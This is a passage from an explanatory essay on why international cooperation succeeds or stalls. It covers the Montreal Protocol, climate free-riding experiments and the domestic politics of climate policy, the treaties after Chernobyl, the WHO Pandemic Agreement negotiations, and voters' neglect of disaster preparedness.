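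The United States would have gained by acting alone even if the EPA had overstated the benefits by a factor of fifty. The EPA's forecast is easy to attack because it runs to 2165. Its value in dollars depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists mark down future benefits, and the EPA used a low one. As Sunstein observes, the agency may also have wanted the treaty to look good.

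The United States was the largest user of ozone-depleting chemicals, and its own share of the benefit from cutting its use was about 65 times the cost. It therefore had good reason to cut whatever other countries did, rather than free ride on their cuts. Sunstein thinks this is a large part of why the United States led on ozone and later resisted limits on greenhouse gases.

### The treaty's design

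The first limits were modest enough for the Europeans to sign, and the treaty made them easy to change. Independent panels regularly review the science, the technology and the economics, and the members adjust the limits in response. The list of controlled chemicals has grown from 8 to more than 90. For a company deciding whether to build a CFC plant in 1988, the prospect of further cuts probably mattered as much as the cuts already agreed.

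The treaty also required members to stop trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and it provided for limits on products containing them. Suppose a country exports a million refrigerators a year and saves £5 on each by using CFCs, so that staying out saves it £5 million a year. Once the countries that buy nine-tenths of its refrigerators have joined and refuse to import them, it saves only £500,000 and loses 900,000 sales. Each new member makes staying out more expensive for the remaining countries, whereas in ordinary free riding the reward for holding back grows as others do more.

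Poorer countries used little CFC but expected to need more, and factories could have moved there. The treaty let these countries increase their use up to a fixed level for ten years, then gave them another ten to halve it. Members later added a fund, initially $240 million, to help poorer countries switch. The original provisions worked, although critics called them vague. According to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, the world had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances by November 2026. That month governments agreed a $695 million budget for the fund for 2027–2029, nearly half of it carried over from earlier years.

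The fund now also helps countries move away from hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses. HFCs do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so members extended the treaty to cover them at a 2016 meeting in Kigali, Rwanda. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

### Recovery

Since about 2000, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by roughly a third relative to their level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The organization runs a scientific assessment every four years with the UN's environment programme. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic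 and 2066 over the Antarctic. Full recovery would therefore come 79 years after the treaty. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole and says that recovery is still on track for later this century. If levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak, the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger.

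Without a treaty, the damage would have spread far beyond Antarctica. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. This overstates what the treaty itself prevented, because no government would have let production grow for that long while the damage was visible. But CFCs clear slowly, so even a response in the 1990s would have left much more of them in the atmosphere than the treaty did.

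The treaty still exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), the emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay recovery by up to a decade.

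## Climate change: an agreed goal and too little effort

In 1992, most of the world's governments signed a treaty to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. Hardly anyone disputed this goal, but the treaty set no limit on any country's emissions. The goal has since become more precise, yet emissions have grown. Ignorance or disagreement about the goal cannot explain this. The standard explanation is free riding, in which each country benefits from other countries' emission cuts without making its own. Economists have modelled this as a game and tested it on students playing for small sums of money, but some political scientists think the explanation is wrong.

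### Sixty years of warnings and promises

Carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas traps heat that the Earth would otherwise lose to space. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers reported that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air might rise by about a quarter by 2000, perhaps enough to change the climate markedly. They discussed spreading reflective particles over the oceans as a remedy, but did not suggest burning less fuel.

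In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5. Three degrees is still the central estimate, so 1979 is a fair date for agreement on the mechanism. In the report's foreword, Verner Suomi warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late," because the oceans would delay the visible warming.

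The climate convention of 1992 resembled the Vienna Convention on ozone, because it committed governments to report and cooperate but not to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits, but only for rich countries, and it took effect in 2005 without the United States. Counted from 1979, the political delay was therefore eighteen years until governments signed a binding measure and twenty-six until it took effect. At Copenhagen in 2009, governments set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C relative to the pre-industrial level. The Paris Agreement of 2015 changed this to "well below" 2°C, with an effort to stop at 1.5°C. Each country must submit a pledge under the agreement, but it decides what to pledge and faces no penalty for missing its target.

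Emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the latest assessment by the UN Environment Programme. That is slightly less than in 2024, but the figures are too uncertain to establish a fall. Emissions growth has slowed from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016.

UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C "imminent and unavoidable". In the best scenario it still thinks possible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to about 1.5°C by 2100. This would require emissions to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but they would fall by only 11 to 15 per cent if every country kept its current pledge. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the pledges put the world on course for 2.6°C this century. Existing policies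 lead to as much as 2.8°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) points out that many governments need stronger policies to meet even their own pledges. Those on track have typically chosen targets so weak that they would beat them on current trends.

About two-thirds of countries have submitted new pledges, according to the UNEP summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the 1992 convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). In November its government stayed away from the annual UN climate conference for the second year running (Volcovici, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*,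 2026).

That conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November without an overarching political agreement (Das, 2026, *COP31 ends with no major deal*). The European Union, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the hosts' proposed pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels (Carbon Brief, 2026, *COP31*). Chatterjee and Kung (2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*) blame the EU and say that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak terms on money. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually sides with developing countries. They also report that governments could not agree on the programme for faster emission cuts or on guidance about what a pledge should contain. Outside the negotiations, around 80 countries signed up to a global target of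 getting 35 per cent of final energy use from electricity by 2035.

### Free riding as a game

In a hypothetical group of ten countries, each unit of pollution that a country cuts costs it 1.00. The cut slows warming slightly, which is worth 0.05 to every country, including the one that paid. On these terms, no country should cut pollution, because the benefit to all ten together is only 0.50 per unit.

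The example can also include a threshold, a level of pollution beyond which harm rises sharply. If the ten countries together supply fewer than 150 units, each loses 15. Once they have supplied 149, the next unit costs the country that buys it 1.00 and saves it 15. Any of the ten would willingly buy that unit, even though the other nine would get the same protection for nothing.

The calculation changes if nobody knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 units, each additional unit in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 0.15 to each country. Slower warming adds 0.05, so the unit is worth 0.20 to the country that buys it and 2.00 to the group. The group should therefore keep buying units at 1.00 each until it reaches 200 and removes the danger. But a country loses 0.80 on each unit it buys, so each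 country leaves the next one to somebody else. This happens even though the possible loss and the average threshold are the same as before.

More generally, if the range is *R* units wide, a unit is worth 15/*R* + 0.05 to the country that pays for it. That exceeds the cost of 1.00 only when *R* is below about 15.8. With these costs, self-interested countries will protect themselves if scientists can locate the threshold to within about 15 units, but not if the range is 20 units wide.

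Game theorists call the case with the wide range a prisoners' dilemma. Each country gains by holding back, even if it believes the others' promises to contribute, although all of them would be better off if nobody held back. With a known threshold, the countries face a coordination game, in which each wants to do its share provided the others do theirs. They can still fail, since no country can supply 150 units alone and one that expects the rest to do nothing should do nothing too. But negotiators can solve that problem by talking, because a country that believes the others' promises has every reason to keep its own.

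Uncertainty about the size of the loss should matter much less. If each country would lose somewhere between 10 and 20 when the threshold is crossed, the average loss is still 15, and the last unit of emission cuts needed to avoid crossing it is still well worth making.

### What players did with real money

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, each player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group had collected €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had left. If not, they risked losing it all. The risk was 90 per cent for ten groups, 50 per cent for another ten and 10 per cent for the last ten.

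Five groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one when it was 50 per cent, and none when it was 10 per cent. Failing at 10 per cent was sensible, because a player who paid nothing kept €36 on average, while one who paid a fair share kept €20 for certain. At 90 per cent, the average for paying nothing fell to €4, so the groups that failed were worse off, and most of them had come close to the target. The players knew the exact target but could not discuss it with one another.

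Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players communicate and varied what they knew. The players were 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten, with the same costs and losses as in the example above, but in euros. Each player could also buy up to ten units at €0.10, which represented ordinary cuts in emissions, while the €1.00 units represented expensive technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then decided how many units to buy. Ten groups played each version of the game.

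| What players knew | Average target proposed | Average group pledge | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold 150, loss €10–20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold 100–200, loss €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold 100–200, loss €10–20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold's location made it collapse. Only four of the twenty groups that faced uncertainty about the threshold reduced the chance of disaster below 100 per cent. These twenty groups set higher targets than the others but contributed about half as much. Each player would have left with €30 for certain if everyone had bought all 20 units, but on average they left with about €19 at most.

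Players also treated pledges differently when they didn't know the threshold. When they knew it, 98 per cent contributed at least what they had promised, and each of the two failures happened because one player contributed less. When they didn't, about four in five contributed less than promised. In a questionnaire afterwards, players said they had used their proposals to encourage the others. Many avoided proposing 200, the only safe number, because a lower target seemed more credible.

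The players did contribute, although the theory predicts no contributions when the range is this wide. The most common choice was to buy only the ten cheap units, much as many governments take the cheap measures against climate change and go no further.

### How narrow the doubt has to be

Some climate scientists hope to detect early warning signals of a tipping point, the climate version of a threshold. Such signals might change how governments behave if they reduced uncertainty about where the tipping point lies. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much this uncertainty would have to fall. They used the same game with five different ranges for the threshold, and 100 students played each version. The second column shows how much a unit is worth to the player who buys it, calculated with the formula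 above.

| Threshold | Value of one more unit to its payer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last unit | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Outcomes changed where the theory predicted, between a range of 10 units and a range of 20. In the 145–155 version, four of the ten groups succeeded and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss, while every group in the 140–160 version suffered it. Trust declined more gradually and was already lower at 145–155. Barrett and Dannenberg treat that version as a success because its results do not differ significantly from those with a known threshold. With ten groups in each, however, a test could easily miss a real difference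 between eight successes and four. The results for the two extreme versions match those of 2012 exactly, so they probably come from the same sessions and not a replication.

The location of the threshold is far less certain in the real climate. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the great polar ice sheets become unstable somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The air now contains more than 420, so the world may already have crossed the threshold. The official temperature goals do not mark a known threshold either. UNEP describes the risk as rising with every fraction of a degree above 1.5°C, so a government that lets warming reach 1.6°C will not see a particular disaster that it could have prevented by stopping sooner.

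Early warning signals might not help much. Barrett and Dannenberg note that they can fail, give false alarms, or narrow the range of possible thresholds too little to change anyone's incentives. They also tend to come late. If a signal located a threshold precisely but only ten years ahead, and replacing the world's power stations, furnaces and vehicles took thirty, governments would have good reason to cooperate but too little time to succeed. In these experiments, people act on a danger when they can see exactly where it begins. With a slow system like the climate, they may not see this until too little time is left to avoid the danger.

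The same reasoning may apply to antibiotics. Barrett and Dannenberg mention that using them beyond some level could make a disease resistant. Nobody knows that level either.

### When someone else gets the benefit

In all these games the players who paid also collected the benefit, usually within the hour. In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Jacquet and colleagues (2013) varied when the benefit came and who received it. Groups of six again had to reach a common target, but this time they would probably lose an extra sum of money if they failed. Some groups would receive that sum the next day and others seven weeks later. For a third set, the experimenters would spend it on planting oak trees, which absorb carbon dioxide and would benefit mostly other people over several decades.

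Most groups succeeded when the money came the next day, fewer did when it came after seven weeks, and none did when they were playing for oak trees. The seven-week delay reduced success much less than the switch to oak trees did. The benefit of the trees would come decades later and go to strangers, so the experiment cannot separate impatience from a lack of generosity, and climate policy requires both patience and generosity. The results suggest that the threshold games overstate how well governments would cooperate, because even a country that knew exactly where a tipping point lay might care little if the harm fell on people born in 2080.

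### From the laboratory to the negotiations

A student who misjudges these games loses only enough money to buy a few lunches. The players also had the same money and the same potential loss, whereas the United States and the Marshall Islands differ in both. Each player decided alone and spent their own money, but a minister spends other people's money and has to persuade a parliament. No player earned a living from pollution, as coal miners and oil companies do, and those groups have allies in parliament.

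The students also had no way to punish free riders, while governments can write penalties into a treaty. The Montreal Protocol did this for CFCs by limiting trade with countries that had not joined, and Barrett and Dannenberg recommend similar measures for climate change. The students in the threshold games contributed only once, but governments meet every year, and a country that has broken promises before may find it harder to convince others of its next one.

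These differences make the percentages useless as forecasts. The comparison between versions is more reliable, because similar students played for the same stakes and succeeded or failed depending on what they knew about the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg also argue that the real negotiations have followed the pattern of their uncertain games, with countries setting ambitious collective goals, pledging too little to meet them, and perhaps cutting emissions by even less than they pledged. The resemblance is striking, but it is weak evidence for free riding, because governments would behave in much the same way if they were simply afraid of their own coal, oil and car industries.

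### Is the real conflict at home?

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that the important conflict over climate policy is distributive, or about who gains and who loses within each country. Owners and workers in fossil fuels and heavy industry lose from climate policy, other groups gain, and a government's policy depends on which side is stronger. If free riding were the main obstacle, they reason, governments would make their efforts depend on what other governments do, and would do little without a treaty to hold everyone to account. They find that the evidence supports neither prediction.

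Much of the history is hard to explain by free riding. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, before any climate treaty existed. When the United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the other members still brought the treaty into force. The American record is especially hard to explain this way. The country joined the Paris Agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again under Trump. What it could gain from other countries' efforts barely changed in those years, but the party in power did. Volcovici reported that Democratic politicians at COP31, after recent victories in the congressional elections, promised that the country would return "with humility".

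Other episodes look more like free riding, or fear of it. In 1997 the US Senate explicitly demanded reciprocity, voting 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that did not also limit emissions from developing countries. But one of the resolution's two leading sponsors, Robert Byrd, represented the coal state of West Virginia, and a condition that developing countries would not accept suited the coal industry. Governments can cite other countries' inaction for domestic reasons, so a government's stated reason is not enough to show that fear of free riding caused the delay.

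Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, object that the two predictions do not follow from the theory of collective action. The ten-country game supports their objection. With a range of 100 units, one more expensive unit is worth 0.20 to the country that pays for it, whether the other countries have supplied 110 units or 180. A free rider therefore has no reason to do less when another country leaves, and the theory would predict the calm reaction to America's departures. Even a free rider will act without a treaty if its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost, as the United States did when it restricted CFCs in aerosols.

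Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) stand by their position in their reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. Kennard and Schnakenberg seem to be right about the logic, but their defence makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the theory, because it allows free riders to act or not act and does not require them to respond to one another. Anyone who thinks free riding is the main cause still has to show that countries would do more if they could not benefit from each other's efforts.

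*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments on public opinion in ten countries with large emissions. In these experiments, a country's climate pledges raised support in other countries only when the pledges were unconditional. A negotiator worried about free riding would instead offer cuts only if others matched them. The experiments measured stated support, which might weaken if voters' fuel bills rose.

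The game also assumes that one country's effort does not change the cost of effort for others. *Catalytic cooperation* (Hale, 2018) challenges the usual treatment of climate change as a tragedy of the commons, in which each user overuses a shared resource. It argues that early action by willing countries can make later action cheaper or more attractive for the rest. For example, a country that helped to make solar panels cheap reduced the cost of a unit for everybody, and some units now pay for themselves. According to UNEP, the growth of solar and wind power has repeatedly exceeded even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement. This helps to explain why emissions are growing more slowly even though the free-riding problem remains unsolved. There is less hope of a similar effect in cement, steel or aviation, where clean methods often still cost more.

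Domestic conflict explains much better than free riding why one country acts and another does not, and why the same country changes its policy after an election. Free riding is more useful for explaining why even willing countries do so much less than their own goal requires. Even a small country with no coal mines or oil companies would bear the full cost of a deep cut in its emissions and receive perhaps a hundredth of the benefit. Nobody has measured how much of the shortfall each explanation accounts for, but the record so far suggests that domestic conflict deserves more attention than it has received in game-theory models.

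The two explanations call for different remedies. Penalties on outsiders address free riding, while compensation for miners and support for new industries address the conflict at home. The EU's border charge on the carbon in certain imports does a little of both, because it protects European manufacturers from competitors who pay nothing for their emissions and gives other governments a reason to tax carbon themselves. According to Chatterjee and Kung, developing countries' complaints at Antalya included the effects of such trade measures.

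## Chernobyl and COVID-19: what a disaster changes

Governments on both sides of the Cold War concluded two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. The accident is a favourite example among the many people who expect a bad enough disaster to break the kind of deadlock that holds back climate policy, including those who hope a warning shot will bring agreement on AI. COVID-19 killed millions of people and disrupted every country, yet the treaty that governments negotiated in response was still not open for signature in late 2026.

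### Policy windows and focusing events

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon proposed that governments change policy when three things coincide: officials recognise a problem, specialists have a workable solution ready, and the politics favour action. Each usually develops on its own schedule. Specialists may refine a proposal for ten years while ministers attend to something else, and an election may bring in a sympathetic government before anyone has written one. A policy window is the short period when all three are present. Someone also has to use the window, and Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who keep a proposal ready and push it at the right moment.

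A focusing event supplies only the first of the three. Thomas Birkland, who studied how disasters reach the political agenda, defined it in the 1990s as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or suggests greater harm to come, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. This timing leaves officials and companies little chance to play down the news first. Birkland did not think such events reliably change policy. *Defocusing disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) reports that he later observed that governments learn less reliably from natural disasters than from man-made ones.

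Kingdon's theory is easy to apply in hindsight, because anyone can say the window was open if a law passed and closed if it did not. The theory is more useful if researchers can check each part separately, for example by looking for a draft law written before the disaster.

### Two treaties in five months

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres away, detected abnormal radiation. The Soviet government publicly admitted the accident only after Swedish officials had asked about it. Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year, and several other countries restricted the sale of contaminated food.

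The accident exposed a gap in international law, since no worldwide treaty obliged a government to warn its neighbours about a radioactive release. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations that promotes and inspects the peaceful use of nuclear energy, had already published guidelines that addressed the problem, but they were not binding. Those published in January 1984 covered mutual assistance after a nuclear accident, and those published in January 1985 covered notification and the exchange of information.

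Political support emerged within three weeks. On 5 May the leaders of seven large industrial democracies called for a treaty on notification, and on 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international early warning system. Experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and drafted two conventions that drew on the guidelines. The IAEA's members adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

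The first convention obliges a government to notify affected countries and the IAEA when an accident may send significant radioactivity across a border. The second sets terms for giving and receiving help, such as who directs foreign experts and who pays them, but does not require anyone to send help.

The IAEA probably saved governments a good deal of time. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference convened by its rivals. The agency also employed both nuclear engineers and lawyers who could draft a treaty. Without it, governments would have had to agree on a forum and experts before discussing the text.

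The accident almost certainly determined the timing, because the guidelines had been available for more than a year and no government had managed to turn them into a treaty. But the two conventions required very little. A country that promises to report its accidents gives up some secrecy and receives the same promise from its neighbours, so it has little to gain from free riding.

Governments moved much more slowly to make reactors safer, which was expensive. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after the accident. It requires members to report on their plants and answer questions from other members, but it sets no detailed technical standards. Chernobyl's last working reactor produced electricity until December 2000.

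### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Two other serious accidents led to no comparable treaty.

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating on the international seven-point scale | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Harm in other countries | None | Contaminated land and food across Europe | Very little |
| Proposal for a binding rule | None of note | Based on guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Swiss proposal of 2013 |
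| Worldwide result | Voluntary inspections | Two treaties within five months | Non-binding action plan |

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a cooling failure and operators' mistakes partly melted a reactor core. Hardly any radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. Conflicting official statements frightened them, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nearly identical accident, had opened twelve days earlier. The United States reformed its regulator and operator training. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but the accident had exposed American failings that the country could correct on its own.

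The Three Mile Island accident still had some influence abroad. In December 1979 the American nuclear industry founded an institute that inspected its members' plants and compared their performance, so that managers felt pressure from their peers. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied the arrangement. In 1982 the IAEA also began offering safety reviews to any country that asked for one. So even an accident that produces no treaty can leave behind institutions that people use after the next one.

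The response to Fukushima is harder to explain by the severity of the accident. An earthquake and tsunami disabled the plant in March 2011, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the same severity rating as Chernobyl, people around the world watched it on television, and the IAEA was better equipped than in 1986. But the action plan its members endorsed six months later was non-binding.

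Winds carried most of the radioactive material from Fukushima out over the Pacific, so neighbouring countries suffered little. The proposed remedy was also much more expensive than the measures adopted after Chernobyl. Switzerland wanted to amend the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety to make owners upgrade existing reactors to prevent long-term contamination. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration. The European Union tightened its own binding rules in 2014, but it already had a legislature and common safety law.

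Three accidents are too few to separate the effect of harm abroad from the effect of cost. But Fukushima shows that a severe accident and a capable international agency are not enough.

### What governments knew before COVID-19

Governments had also agreed on binding rules for epidemics before 2020. They began revising the International Health Regulations in 1995 and finished in 2005, two years after SARS, a deadly new coronavirus, spread to more than two dozen countries. The new rules required every country to be able to detect, report and respond to dangerous outbreaks by 2012. By 2014, only about a third reported that they could.

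Official warnings continued throughout this period. In 2011 a committee that had reviewed the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic told the WHO that the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic" or a similar emergency. In 2016 British officials rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with one. In 2018 the WHO added "Disease X", meaning an unknown pathogen, to its list of research priorities. The US intelligence agencies warned in January 2019 that the country remained vulnerable to a large outbreak. That September an international board convened by the WHO and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people.

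Preparation was poor even in rich countries. The American government had not replaced most of the roughly 85 million N95 masks that the national stockpile handed out in 2009. Britain had put into practice only eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus by June 2020, several months into the real pandemic. In October 2019 the average country scored 40 out of 100 on the Global Health Security Index, a measure of preparedness. The United States ranked first and Britain second, yet both later had many more deaths per person than several countries ranked below them. The index evidently missed some important factors, such as how quickly a government uses its capacity.

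Nobody could say when a pandemic would come, which weakens a minister's incentive to prepare. If the chance were 2 per cent a year, to take an invented figure, a minister who served for three years would face a risk of about 6 per cent, while the risk over fifty years would be 64 per cent. The country should prepare, but the minister who pays for the masks will probably have left office before anyone needs them. By the definition used for asbestos, however, a pandemic was arguably imminent all along, because specialists expected serious harm at a time they could not predict, and laboratories take years to build and staff take years to train.

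### From a proposal to the Pandemic Agreement

Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, proposed a pandemic treaty in November 2020. About two dozen national leaders backed the proposal in March 2021, and the WHO's members agreed that December to negotiate one. They missed their deadline of May 2024. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's decision-making body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and the WHO describes it as legally binding. No country had voted against it in committee, although eleven had abstained. The United States took no part in the vote because President Trump had ordered its withdrawal from the WHO that January.

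Governments agreed sooner on one smaller measure. In June 2024 they amended the health regulations to create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and the change became binding on most countries in September 2025. Like the notification convention of 1986, this improved an existing system.

The Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force. According to the Pan American Health Organization, it will open for signature only after governments adopt an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, and 60 countries must then ratify it.

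Under the annex, a country that finds a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and the genetic sequence. In return, companies that use them would share the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests. Under the main agreement, participating manufacturers are to make 20 per cent of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

Poorer countries have reason to want the exchange in writing. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because companies were using them to develop vaccines that it could not afford. The dispute led in 2011 to a WHO arrangement under which companies sign contracts, but it covers only influenza. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other governments banned travellers from the region.

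The main dispute is over when a company's obligations begin. Once a sequence is freely available online, the country that supplied it has nothing left to bargain with. In December 2025 more than 80 states, mostly developing countries, submitted draft contracts that would bind users from the moment they gain access, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026). The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that strict terms at the earliest stage would slow research and burden small companies, and that users might obtain pathogens elsewhere.

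Both sides have a point. A researcher who studies a sequence for a week may never make anything from it, so heavy obligations at that stage could discourage useful work. But a promise to negotiate after a vaccine exists would be hardest to keep at that point, when rich countries want every dose.

By July 2026, negotiators were discussing two models. The African group wants countries and regions to keep samples and raw data themselves and give users access through a network coordinated by the WHO. The EU would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different levels of access. Buder notes that both models include binding contracts and permanent identifiers that would let people trace a sequence to the sample it came from. The disagreement has therefore narrowed, but not enough for negotiators to agree on a text.

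The timetable has slipped repeatedly. According to WHO (2026), negotiators agreed on 1 May 2026 that they needed more time. Three weeks later the Assembly gave them another year and told them to work on legally binding contracts. In June the WHO published its *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), asking for help to finish the annex. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly all the regional blocs that spoke at the opening of the September round pressed for contracts with manufacturers.

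Delegations in that round were still discussing the meaning of "pathogen with pandemic potential". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Ramakrishnan, too, writes for the Third World Network, but the official record also shows the slow progress.

In November France's global health ambassador, Anne-Claire Amprou, returned to help lead the talks. She had co-chaired the final stage of negotiations on the main agreement. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes the head of the WHO telling negotiators that they did not need "a perfect system for all time". The session ended without an annex. The WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives a target of May 2027, more than six years after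 Michel's proposal.

The window after COVID-19 met two of Kingdon's three conditions but lacked a ready solution. Nobody doubted the problem, and many leaders publicly wanted a treaty. But no agreed text on sharing existed outside influenza, and the exchange involves far more money than a duty to report an accident. By the time negotiators had identified the difficult questions, the emergency was over. The delay also reflects conflicting interests, which a better draft in 2020 would not have removed.

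### Preparedness money after the emergency

Funding for preparedness has also been falling. American states and localities have lost about $11.4 billion in pandemic response money since the start of 2025, according to *Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky, 2026). Some of this was emergency COVID-19 money that would have run out eventually, so the figure overstates the loss of permanent capacity. Federal health agencies say they need much more money for future emergencies (CIDRAP, *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*). The US government has also proposed to stop funding the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), according to *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026).

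Like the United States, Germany plans to cut funding for global health and crisis preparedness in its 2027 budget, even as defence spending rises, according to Sassmannshausen's *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back* (2026). Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026) found that Britain made the largest cut in foreign aid for health this year, whereas Japan increased its contribution. Health aid pays for much besides pandemic preparedness, but it supports many of the laboratories and clinics that would detect a new disease first.

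These cuts fit the cycle of rising and falling spending that Heerma van Voss described. They also suggest that governments expect few political consequences from them.

### What voters reward

The best-known evidence that voters neglect prevention comes from Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage in America's 3,141 counties. For each election, they added up the previous three years' spending on relief, including payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, including flood defences and emergency planning. They then compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for national swings and the previous election result.

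An increase in disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person raised a county's vote for the president's party by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra estimated how preparedness spending affected later damage. Counties that received 1 per cent more preparedness spending over two presidential terms suffered about 0.105 per cent less damage in the next term. Nationally, 1 per cent of preparedness spending over two terms was $6.7 million, and 0.105 per cent of the average damage in a term was $49.4 million, so each dollar spent saved an estimated $7.37 in a single term.

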